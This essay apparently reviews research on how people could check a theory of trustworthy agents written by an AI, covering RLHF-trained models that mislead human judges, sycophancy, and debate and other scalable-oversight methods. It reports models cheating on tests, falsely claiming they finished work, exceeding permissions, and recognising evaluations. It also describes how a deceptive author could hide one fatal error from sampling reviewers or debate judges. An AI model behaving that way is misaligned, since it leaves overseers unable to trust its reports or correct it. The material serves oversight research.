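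An AI system might defend its theory with arguments that reviewers can't follow, using concepts unlike any that people have or rules of thumb drawn from more data than anyone could read. A machine can check a proof that reviewers don't understand, but it can't do the same for an argument that the theory sets the right requirements. Reviewers could reject every such argument they can't follow, but they might then discard a correct theory.

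There is therefore most reason to expect persuasive errors in the theory's requirements and least in its proofs. The seriousness of the problem depends partly on how strongly training on approval favours convincing mistakes, which researchers have tried to measure.

### Whether training on approval misleads people

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements. Further training then pushes the first model towards answers the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to spot.

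In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it once with a reward model based on people's ratings of similar arguments, and once with a reward model based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. In the other task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward imitated people in a pilot study, who had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

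The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten student programmers, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which answers came from the trained model.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after training |
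|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't making less effort. The question-answering model had become better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for one option, whereas before training it sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the judges' own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set.

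The experiment behind these results had serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that, during training, the software had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passages. Neither the language model nor the reward model had much chance of learning which answers were right, so the main thing training could improve was how convincing the answers sounded.

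Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both models the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and better prompts, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They repeated neither the study with human judges nor the training on ratings of arguments. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problems cut short.

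Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was deliberate, since real raters often lack the time to consult a long source. Chandna and colleagues agree that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. They object that the experiment doesn't show how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

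They are right about that, and the percentages in the table are not a sound basis for predicting how a current model would behave. But the faulty experiment may resemble the review of a theory's requirements more closely than the corrected one does. A reward model without access to the passage can only reward answers that sound right. People who rate arguments about what a trustworthy agent must do also have no passage to check them against. The comparison isn't exact, because an AI system may understand the question better than its raters do, whereas the model in the experiment was also missing most of the passage.

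### Agreement and persuasion

Training can also teach a model to agree with people too readily (sycophancy), even when the people in the training data are always right. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses training data in which users correctly give the greatest common divisor of two numbers, such as 6 for 48 and 18, and the model confirms the answer. The model nevertheless learns to confirm users' answers in general, including wrong ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which a bias in people's preferences passes into the reward and then into the model's behaviour.

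Sycophancy makes it harder to review a theory by questioning the AI system that wrote it. If a reviewer asks whether a requirement is too weak, and the system apologises and strengthens it, the system may have recognised a mistake, or it may have learned that people who ask such questions usually want a change. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the two look the same from outside. A reviewer with a mistaken objection could make a correct theory worse and feel reassured by the system's agreement.

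People can also trust a model that is nearly always wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. For some participants, the adviser argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and for others it always argued for the right one.

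Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned whom to trust. A consistently wrong adviser persuaded them 21 per cent of the time, and a consistently right one 67 per cent. Without that feedback, the wrong adviser persuaded people 48 per cent of the time and the right one 38 per cent. Jones and colleagues conclude that the adviser's record made no difference when people got no feedback. Participants were also easier to persuade when they had been unsure of their original answer. In one experiment, people who had just seen the adviser get four questions wrong still accepted its view 61 per cent of the time on a question they had felt unsure about.

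The experiment doesn't measure accidental error, because the model was told to persuade. The participants in the first experiment were students, and their conversations averaged 1.2 minutes, so experts with months to study a theory should do better. But reviewers of a theory's requirements would get no feedback, and few would be confident of their own answers. A long record of success with theorems would probably increase their trust in the AI system without showing whether it was right about anything else.

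### Whether better models would solve the problem

*Anti-Slop Interventions?* (Demski, 2025) describes asking language models to solve technical problems in Demski's own research. Their proofs looked plausible at first, but on close reading one of the steps assumed the conclusion. Demski had expected the models to write valid steps but fail to reach the conclusion, because a model that has read many proofs should find valid steps fairly easy to write. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled Demski for a while, and the holes in proofs from OpenAI's o1 took longer to find.

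A wrong theory that looks right is one form of what people call "AI slop", and Demski takes seriously Wentworth's argument that slop could be more dangerous than scheming. In Wentworth's scenario, a company asks an early but powerful AI system how to make much stronger systems safe. The answer looks fine, so the company acts on it and speeds up AI self-improvement before anyone notices that the problem is still unsolved.

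One participant in the discussion objects that an AI that produces slop just doesn't work very well. If its safety ideas sound good but fail, its ideas for improving itself should fail too, so it should never become dangerous. More capable systems would make fewer mistakes. The critic also doubts that slop would change the outcome, because a company determined to build a more powerful system will go ahead whether its AI gives a convincing wrong answer or admits that it doesn't know.

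Demski replies that people can test the immediate effects of a self-improvement quickly, but not the long-term ones. They would discard ideas that obviously failed and keep those that seemed to work, including some that would cause trouble later. Demski once watched a developer try a tool that builds whole applications from a short description. The developer called it magic after a few simple examples, but grew less and less excited over the next few hours. Demski expects later tools to impress people for days, then for weeks, without overcoming the underlying weakness. Demski accepts that the argument depends partly on companies being willing to stop when an AI system's answer is "I don't know".

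Later events in mathematics have largely supported the critic. AI systems that once wrote circular arguments can now find machine-checkable proofs, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. Demski had already suggested guarding against false proofs by asking the model for a machine-checkable version and counting it as a failure if the model can't provide one.

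Progress with prose proofs has been less even. *IMProofBench* (2025) tests models on research-level problems, and the problem setters classify the errors. Claude Opus 4.6 made logical errors in 40 per cent of its responses, while GPT-5.4 offered something useful to experts in about 60 per cent of its attempts. According to *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Claude Opus 4.8 at first endorsed incorrect proofs in published papers and defended them with plausible but unfounded arguments. It once invented a reference when asked for a specific one. Within months, however, GPT-6.1 Sol was finding counterexamples to theorems in hundreds of preprints.

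Newer models are also less likely to exaggerate their success, at least on some tests. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from early 2026 for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 per cent of its attempts. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's June report on Claude Fable 5, gives a rate of 4.6 per cent for dishonest summaries of coding work, down from 65.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI tested for overreach rather than false claims, by checking whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks would exceed their permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

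Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. In a separate report, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

The critic is therefore right that better models make fewer mistakes, and a sufficiently capable one might produce a correct theory. Developers can measure progress on coding and factual tests because they know whether the code works or the fact is true, but they have no comparable test of whether a theory sets the right requirements. Honesty about code may carry over to philosophy, but a falling error rate on coding tasks doesn't show that it will. Even a perfectly honest system could believe that a mistaken requirement was sound and explain it well.

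### Deliberate deception

Everything so far assumes that the AI system isn't trying to mislead its reviewers. If it is, they need to check more strictly, because a deceptive system can choose the most damaging error that the checks are likely to miss.

Suppose a theory has 200 definitions and reviewers examine 20 of them in full, chosen at random. If ten definitions contain accidental mistakes, the reviewers have about a 66 per cent chance of examining at least one of them, which would give them reason to check the rest. A deceptive author needs only one bad definition, and the reviewers have a 10 per cent chance of examining it. To guard against such an author, they would have to examine every definition, even those that seem routine. They would also have to consider that the system's explanations, and any reviews by copies of it, might be part of the deception.

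Good behaviour in tests would be less reassuring, because a system that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting, partly because there is evidence that it can recognise evaluations.

Reviewers who find a mistake may not be able to tell whether it was an honest error or an attempt to mislead them. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants knew when their adviser had often been wrong, but they rated honest error and instructions to mislead as almost equally likely explanations. The adviser had been instructed to mislead them and could have answered the questions correctly.

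## Ways to detect a persuasive error

Reviewers can find a mistake without knowing whether it was honest. They can examine the work itself (output-focused checking) or who produced it and how (process-focused checking). In Carlsmith's example, someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics, or look into the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it. Most people do some of both, and rely more on the second when they struggle with the text.

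### Trying to break a result

The easiest way to test a general claim is to compute small cases. The false resampling theorem covered every pair of rain gauges and every kind of weather, but a program can start with gauges that show only "wet" or "dry" and weather that is only "rain" or "no rain". That leaves eight possible outcomes, so a candidate counterexample is eight probabilities that add up to 1. The program computes the errors before and after resampling, adjusts the probabilities slightly, and keeps any change that brings the result closer to breaking the bound. If the error after resampling exceeds nine times the larger of the errors before it, the program repeats the calculation with enough digits to rule out rounding error as the cause.

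Numerical work revealed the error in the resampling theorem after careful reading had missed it, and the same approach works on a large scale. In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) used an AI system to look for errors in more than 65,000 mathematics papers. The system constructed counterexamples in every field it covered. Rivin reports errors in 11.4 per cent of the papers on dynamical systems and 6.1 per cent of those on category theory. The system also found mistakes in seven papers by Euler and in Rivin's own work.

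A search like this tests whether a statement is true, not whether its definitions fit real agents. A search that finds no counterexample is also weak evidence when the claim covers infinitely many cases. But for some claims about self-trust, a search can be complete. Maggesi and Perini Brogi's program for the logic of provability always ends with either a proof or a finite counterexample. The counterexamples are diagrams of "worlds" joined by arrows, where □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world its arrows lead to. A single world with no arrows refutes □φ → φ if φ is false there, because □φ is still true when there are no arrows to follow. However, this logic can't express claims like "for every number n, agent n waits", and the harder version of the button-pressing argument depends on that kind of claim.

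Researchers can also build a small agent that follows the theory and see what it does. Suppose the agent's theory contains the trust schema for itself. If the researchers give the agent a suggester that looks for proofs in favour of terrible actions, the suggester can follow the proof of Löb's theorem to produce one. The agent then does something terrible in a simulation, which is harder to overlook than an axiom in an appendix. Toy agents test definitions and requirements as well as theorems, since researchers may find that they can't build anything that meets the theory's conditions, or that they dislike what they have built.

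Running the button-pressing agents can't refute their theory, but a curious programmer might ask why every agent waited and find the same argument in every log. Toy agents can also take a lot of work, as Kumar and Fallenstein found with Botworld, and they are very different from the highly capable successors the theory is supposed to cover.

### Deriving the result again

A second team can try to prove a theorem without seeing the original proof, so that its fluent writing can't mislead them. This makes sense only for the few results that everything else depends on, because the team has to find a proof as well as check it.

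A second opinion adds little if both teams tend to make the same mistakes. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports that the errors different language models catch are surprisingly uncorrelated, which is a good reason to use several. It also warns that all of them together might still miss some categories of error.

The second team's result depends on what they are asked to work out. If they derive what T₀ proves in the button example, they will reach the same conclusion as the first team, because the proof is valid. If they instead work out from the agents' code what each agent does, they will find that no agent presses the button. A useful instruction is therefore to predict the agents' behaviour without using the agents' own theory.

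### Asking for more detail

Reviewers can also ask for a finer breakdown of each step in a proof, on the principle that a false step is hard to expand honestly. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) describes a procedure for having a language model do this. Every step starts as "open". The model rewrites the step in more detail and lists the parts of the proof, the published results and the trivial facts that the step relies on. It may mark the step "verified" only if it has a proof or a precise source for each outside result and has confirmed that the result applies. It may mark the step "flawed" only if it has pointed to a definite mistake and then reconsidered whether the mistake is real. The proof passes only if every step is verified, and the model rejects it after five rounds without progress.

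Sun tested this on 21 research-level proofs, of which experts had judged 11 valid and 10 invalid. The procedure rejected all 10 invalid proofs and accepted eight of the valid ones. GPT-5.4, reading each proof as a whole, correctly rejected an average of 7.7 invalid proofs and accepted 8.3 valid ones. A simpler method that checked one sentence at a time, without the lists, got nine of each right. It matched the full procedure's total of 18 but accepted one invalid proof. For a theory that might guide AI successors, catching that invalid proof is worth wrongly rejecting one more valid one.

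Twenty-one proofs are too few to settle which method is best. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly when simply asked to find flaws or gaps, though Sun suspects it may have seen related material in training.

One of the false alarms concerned a valid proof that divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix, although its stated conditions allowed those entries to be zero. Specialists assume the entries are positive without saying so. A new theory of agents has no specialists with shared conventions, so a reviewer who objected to every unstated assumption would often be right.

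This method should work well on errors like the misused approximation in the resampling proof, but it might not, because that proof already included a passage defending the step. The method tests only proofs, so it won't expose a bad requirement. If every step follows from that requirement, a longer version of each step will too.

### Planting known errors

People running a review can measure how much their reviewers miss by deliberately putting errors into a document and counting how many the reviewers find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* did this with ten psychology papers and 100 errors, based on a list of 62 kinds. The first set of errors was too easy, and AI models caught nearly all of them. To make good errors, the experimenters had to delete text as well as insert mistakes.

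A theory of agents has many conditions that someone could remove or loosen to test reviewers. One test could drop the requirement that an expected utility converges. Another could let a formal system assert its own soundness where the original let it assert only the soundness of a weaker system. If reviewers approved the altered copy, their approval of the original would be weaker evidence that it is correct.

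Results for AI reviewers vary widely. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers. Two reviewing systems designed for machine-learning papers caught less than 3 per cent in either field, while the strongest systems caught 57 to 73 per cent of even the subtle errors. An average can hide a weakness: GPT-5.5 in one set-up caught 80 per cent of one type of error but 22 per cent of another. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a test of several smaller or simpler tools on 115 papers, in which the best caught 27 per cent. Sometimes that tool recorded the error in its working log but left it out of the review.

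Reviewers can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose they catch 80 of 100 planted errors and also find eight real ones. If both sorts are equally hard to spot, there were about ten real errors, and about two remain. But an AI system trained on reviewers' verdicts will rarely make errors that they catch easily. Its errors are likely to be harder to spot than the planted ones, so many more than two could remain. The method also doesn't count false alarms unless someone checks the reviewers' other complaints.

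Carlsmith suggests planting errors in philosophical arguments too. Experimenters would write subtly bad arguments, find people who can't see what is wrong with them, and test whether AI help lets those people find the flaw. This could work for narrow questions on which philosophers agree. But in arguments about what a theory of reflective reasoning must satisfy, experimenters can plant only mistakes they already recognize.

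### Settling a long argument at one step

Scalable oversight methods use AI to help human judges evaluate more than they could alone. In one such method, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who is less capable than either.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains how debate might work for a large change to a computer program. One AI writes the code, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI defends the function by tracing what it does, and the second disputes one line of the trace, where the function calls a library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is in use. A person can look that up and decide the debate without reading the rest of the code.

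The same approach works on very long arguments. Suppose an argument has 1,048,576 steps and one is wrong. The critic says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After 20 choices, a single step is left. The judge checks that step, and the critic loses if it is sound.

*AI safety via debate* (2018), the original proposal, proved that a judge with polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes some claims about every case, which are hard to check without an opponent. For example, if one debater says that no selection from a list of numbers adds up to 97, the other can refute this by naming a selection that does, so the claim must be true if a perfect opponent can't name one.

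The judge may not need to read much of the debate either. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit with a million logic gates can answer a question, a judge can decide the debate by inspecting at most 23 bits of it. This is encouraging for anyone who has to review a very long theory in little time, but it assumes that the judge can evaluate each bit correctly.

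### A flaw that neither side can find

Perfect play is a large assumption, because the critic has to know where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics questions and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated argument problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it has no prime factors by choosing some number X and saying that there are none below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but would have to factor the number to say reliably which. If the judge checks a smaller range chosen at random, the dishonest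 debater's claim will almost certainly be true for that range.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool anyone for long, since a judge could learn that factoring is hard and that a missing objection means little. They were more worried about their physics debates, where the dishonest arguments looked like the honest ones. In their account, a dishonest debater chooses a relevant subclaim that has about an even chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. After enough rounds, either the claim under discussion is true or the debater has collected many plausible false assumptions.

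The judge can't side with a critic merely for saying "There must be a mistake somewhere," because a dishonest critic could say that about any long, correct argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish only arguments that are short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that overturning them would take many flaws.

Prover-estimator debate, the subject of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 paper, can let a debater defeat a flawed argument without finding the flaw. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of 100 subclaims is false and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each a 99 per cent chance of being true. The prover will struggle to find one where that estimate is far off, so the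 estimator wins and the judge rejects the argument.

An honest prover can still win if the argument is stable. A breakdown into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug have positive results. Overturning a quarter of those would remove the majority, so an error rate of 1/4 can make the conclusion certain to change, and ρ is 4. A claim that needs all of 1,000 subclaims to be true is much less stable. One false subclaim in an unknown place makes the claim false, but each subclaim has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the false one, so ρ is 1,000.

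This protocol rejects some correct arguments because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. That matters little for a long mathematical proof, which a proof assistant can check anyway, but it could matter a great deal for an argument that a theory's definitions or requirements are right, if the argument depends on many uncertain judgements. People could reasonably distrust such an argument, though it might be the only one available.

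The paper's history is also an example of the problem it addresses. In the earlier version, a flawed definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the paper's six authors found the mistake and corrected the definition.

### How well debate has worked

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments on debate. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer questions about a passage. Later studies had more success when the debaters could quote from a passage that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed. Reviewers of a theory are mostly in that position, since they have the whole text but need help understanding it.

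Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five experiments about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each, and the judge chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, true or false, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

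The improvement is real but smaller than it sounds. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic, and the debate group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so even random answers after the debate would have raised its score. Combining several judges' votes, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. A reviewer who is wrong about a third of the time on yes-or-no questions still isn't ready to approve a successor.

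Debates did not reliably help AI judges. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after debates, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges, some with planted false beliefs, discuss the debates. Discussion improved panels of seven varied judges from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, but panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. Reviewers of a theory would do better to record their verdicts before they confer.

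Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps. One model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, with right and wrong answers weighted equally. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers, because the critic could name an input that made the program fail. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judges also tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it.

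Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so most of the benefit came from a single good critique. Elasky and colleagues propose testing in advance whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. This is sensible advice for reviewing proofs, but comparing the critic with the judge requires an answer key, and nobody has one for a theory's requirements.

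Debate can also be part of training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to fool it, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the same model also trained as a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic, 72.6 per cent without it, and 77.3 per cent when the model was trained with the correct answers.

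In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle point. An objection to a theory of reflective reasoning could easily take more than 150 words. The judge also had to assess only whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning behind it was sound.

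### Splitting up a judgement

Reviewers can also divide a large review into easy questions without using a debate. People, or AI systems that imitate them, answer the questions, and someone combines the answers. Carlsmith doubts that this can replace expertise. A large team of ordinary online workers would probably fail to evaluate new work in string theory, no matter how finely the task was divided or how many AI debates they listened to.

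Bowkis and colleagues have two more specific objections. The first is that some subtasks will still need judgement. For example, a safety assessment might depend on how much an experiment on one specially trained model reveals about a different model. Experts can disagree about that, and a wrong answer could invalidate any assessment that relies on the experiment. For a theory of reflective reasoning, "Does this agent ever press the button?" is a good subtask, but "How far should an agent trust a successor cleverer than itself?" is nearly as hard as the original question. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a task is worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but say that nobody knows how often this holds in alignment research.

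Their second objection is that the answers are hard to recombine. Each answer may be a probability, and the probabilities may depend on one another in ways that checking pairs of findings would miss. Suppose Ann and Ben each toss a fair coin, and a third person reports whether the coins match. Any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Dependencies among research papers can be just as hard to see, and they can change suddenly. If a new AI system learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do so fails at once.

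Prover-estimator debate partly allows for this, because the estimator can give probabilities for combinations of answers. But the computation required grows very quickly with the number of subclaims at each level. The bound in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is more than a billion when q is 10.

Reviewers could instead base their decision on a few key papers, but they would then have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking an AI system to replace a large body of work with a few new studies that capture its findings. A second system would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would measure how much of the original findings the new studies preserved. Reviewers would have less to read, but if the original conclusions shared a mistaken assumption, the new studies could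 preserve that too.

Both objections apply mainly to definitions and requirements, since checking a formal proof needs no judgement.

### Judging the author

Carlsmith illustrates process-focused checking with a police investigator questioning a suspect, Bob. Bob gives a detailed and consistent account of the night of the murder, and the investigator believes it, partly because an ordinary person would find it hard to invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could invent one easily, so the same account would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager's review might catch an employee's accidental bugs but miss hidden ones, so the manager also needs some reason to think the employee isn't hiding any.

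Reviewers usually have such reasons for human authors without looking for them, but they have to collect them for an AI system. Carlsmith describes two main sources. One is evidence from inside the system about what it is trying to do. If the tools for finding this evidence were good enough, people could establish that the system was doing its best, though a sincere author can still be wrong about what makes an agent trustworthy.

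The other source is the system's record on questions that experts can settle. Suppose people can check physics problems of difficulty one and two, but not three. They can train a system on the first level and test it on the second. If it does well, they have some evidence that it will do well on the third. Experimenters can also keep recent research out of the training data and see whether the system, working with people from outside the field, reproduces it. The resampling theorem, whose refutation appeared in October 2025, would make a good test for a model whose training data ends before then.

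Bowkis and colleagues also recommend testing the reviewers' methods on tasks that only specialists can judge. For example, one could show mathematicians from other fields the infinite series of theories in the button example and see whether AI help leads them to notice that every theory in the series proves something false.

The inference from settled questions to unsettled ones is weakest for conceptual claims. Problems of difficulty three are presumably like those of difficulty two, only harder. But whether a trustworthy agent must tile is a different kind of question from whether a proof is valid, so a thousand valid proofs are little evidence that a system can answer it correctly. Testers could use philosophical questions instead, but the ones with agreed answers are unrepresentative because people agree about them, and a system could get them all right by repeating the usual view. On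 a disputed question such as Newcomb's problem, the system's score would depend on the marker's own view.

Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with training. Developers may want a system that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest, but they can more easily train one to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests measure honesty poorly, learning to predict their results may not help the system design good experiments. To find out whether it does, developers need either a theory of how AI systems carry skills from one task to another or a better way to judge the experiments themselves. A scheming system could also answer the checkable questions well and save its errors for the rest.

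Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly hopeful. AI systems that were good at experimental research could test many methods of oversight and study how skills carry over, far faster than people can. People could check the results of these experiments, so this work could progress before the philosophical questions are solved. That progress would improve the evidence about an AI author, though for a theory's requirements the last step would still be an inference that nobody had been able to test.

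### Three known errors

The table applies the output-focused methods to three errors. The button-pressing argument is the harder version, in which every theory in the series is consistent. The vacuous theorem says that every consistent agent with complete self-trust is safe. The table omits planted errors and tests on settled questions because they measure how reliable a reviewer or an author is and don't examine a particular argument. Except for the numerical refutation of the resampling theorem, the entries are judgements made with hindsight.

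| Method | Button-pressing argument | Resampling theorem | Vacuous theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample search | No; no finite run contradicts it | Yes, and it did | No; there are no counterexamples |
| Toy agents | Perhaps, if someone asks why every agent waits | Not applicable | Probably, when the agent proves something false |
| Independent derivation | Yes, if the second team works out what the agents do | Probably, unless it uses the same approximation | Unlikely; the proof is valid |
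| Finer breakdown of steps | Only if it covers the move from "T₀ proves it" to "it is true" | Probably, if it demands the approximation's conditions | Perhaps; the proof never uses the definition of "safe" |
| Debate | Yes, if the critic shows that each agent waits | Yes, if the critic finds a counterexample | Yes, if the critic thinks of Löb's theorem |
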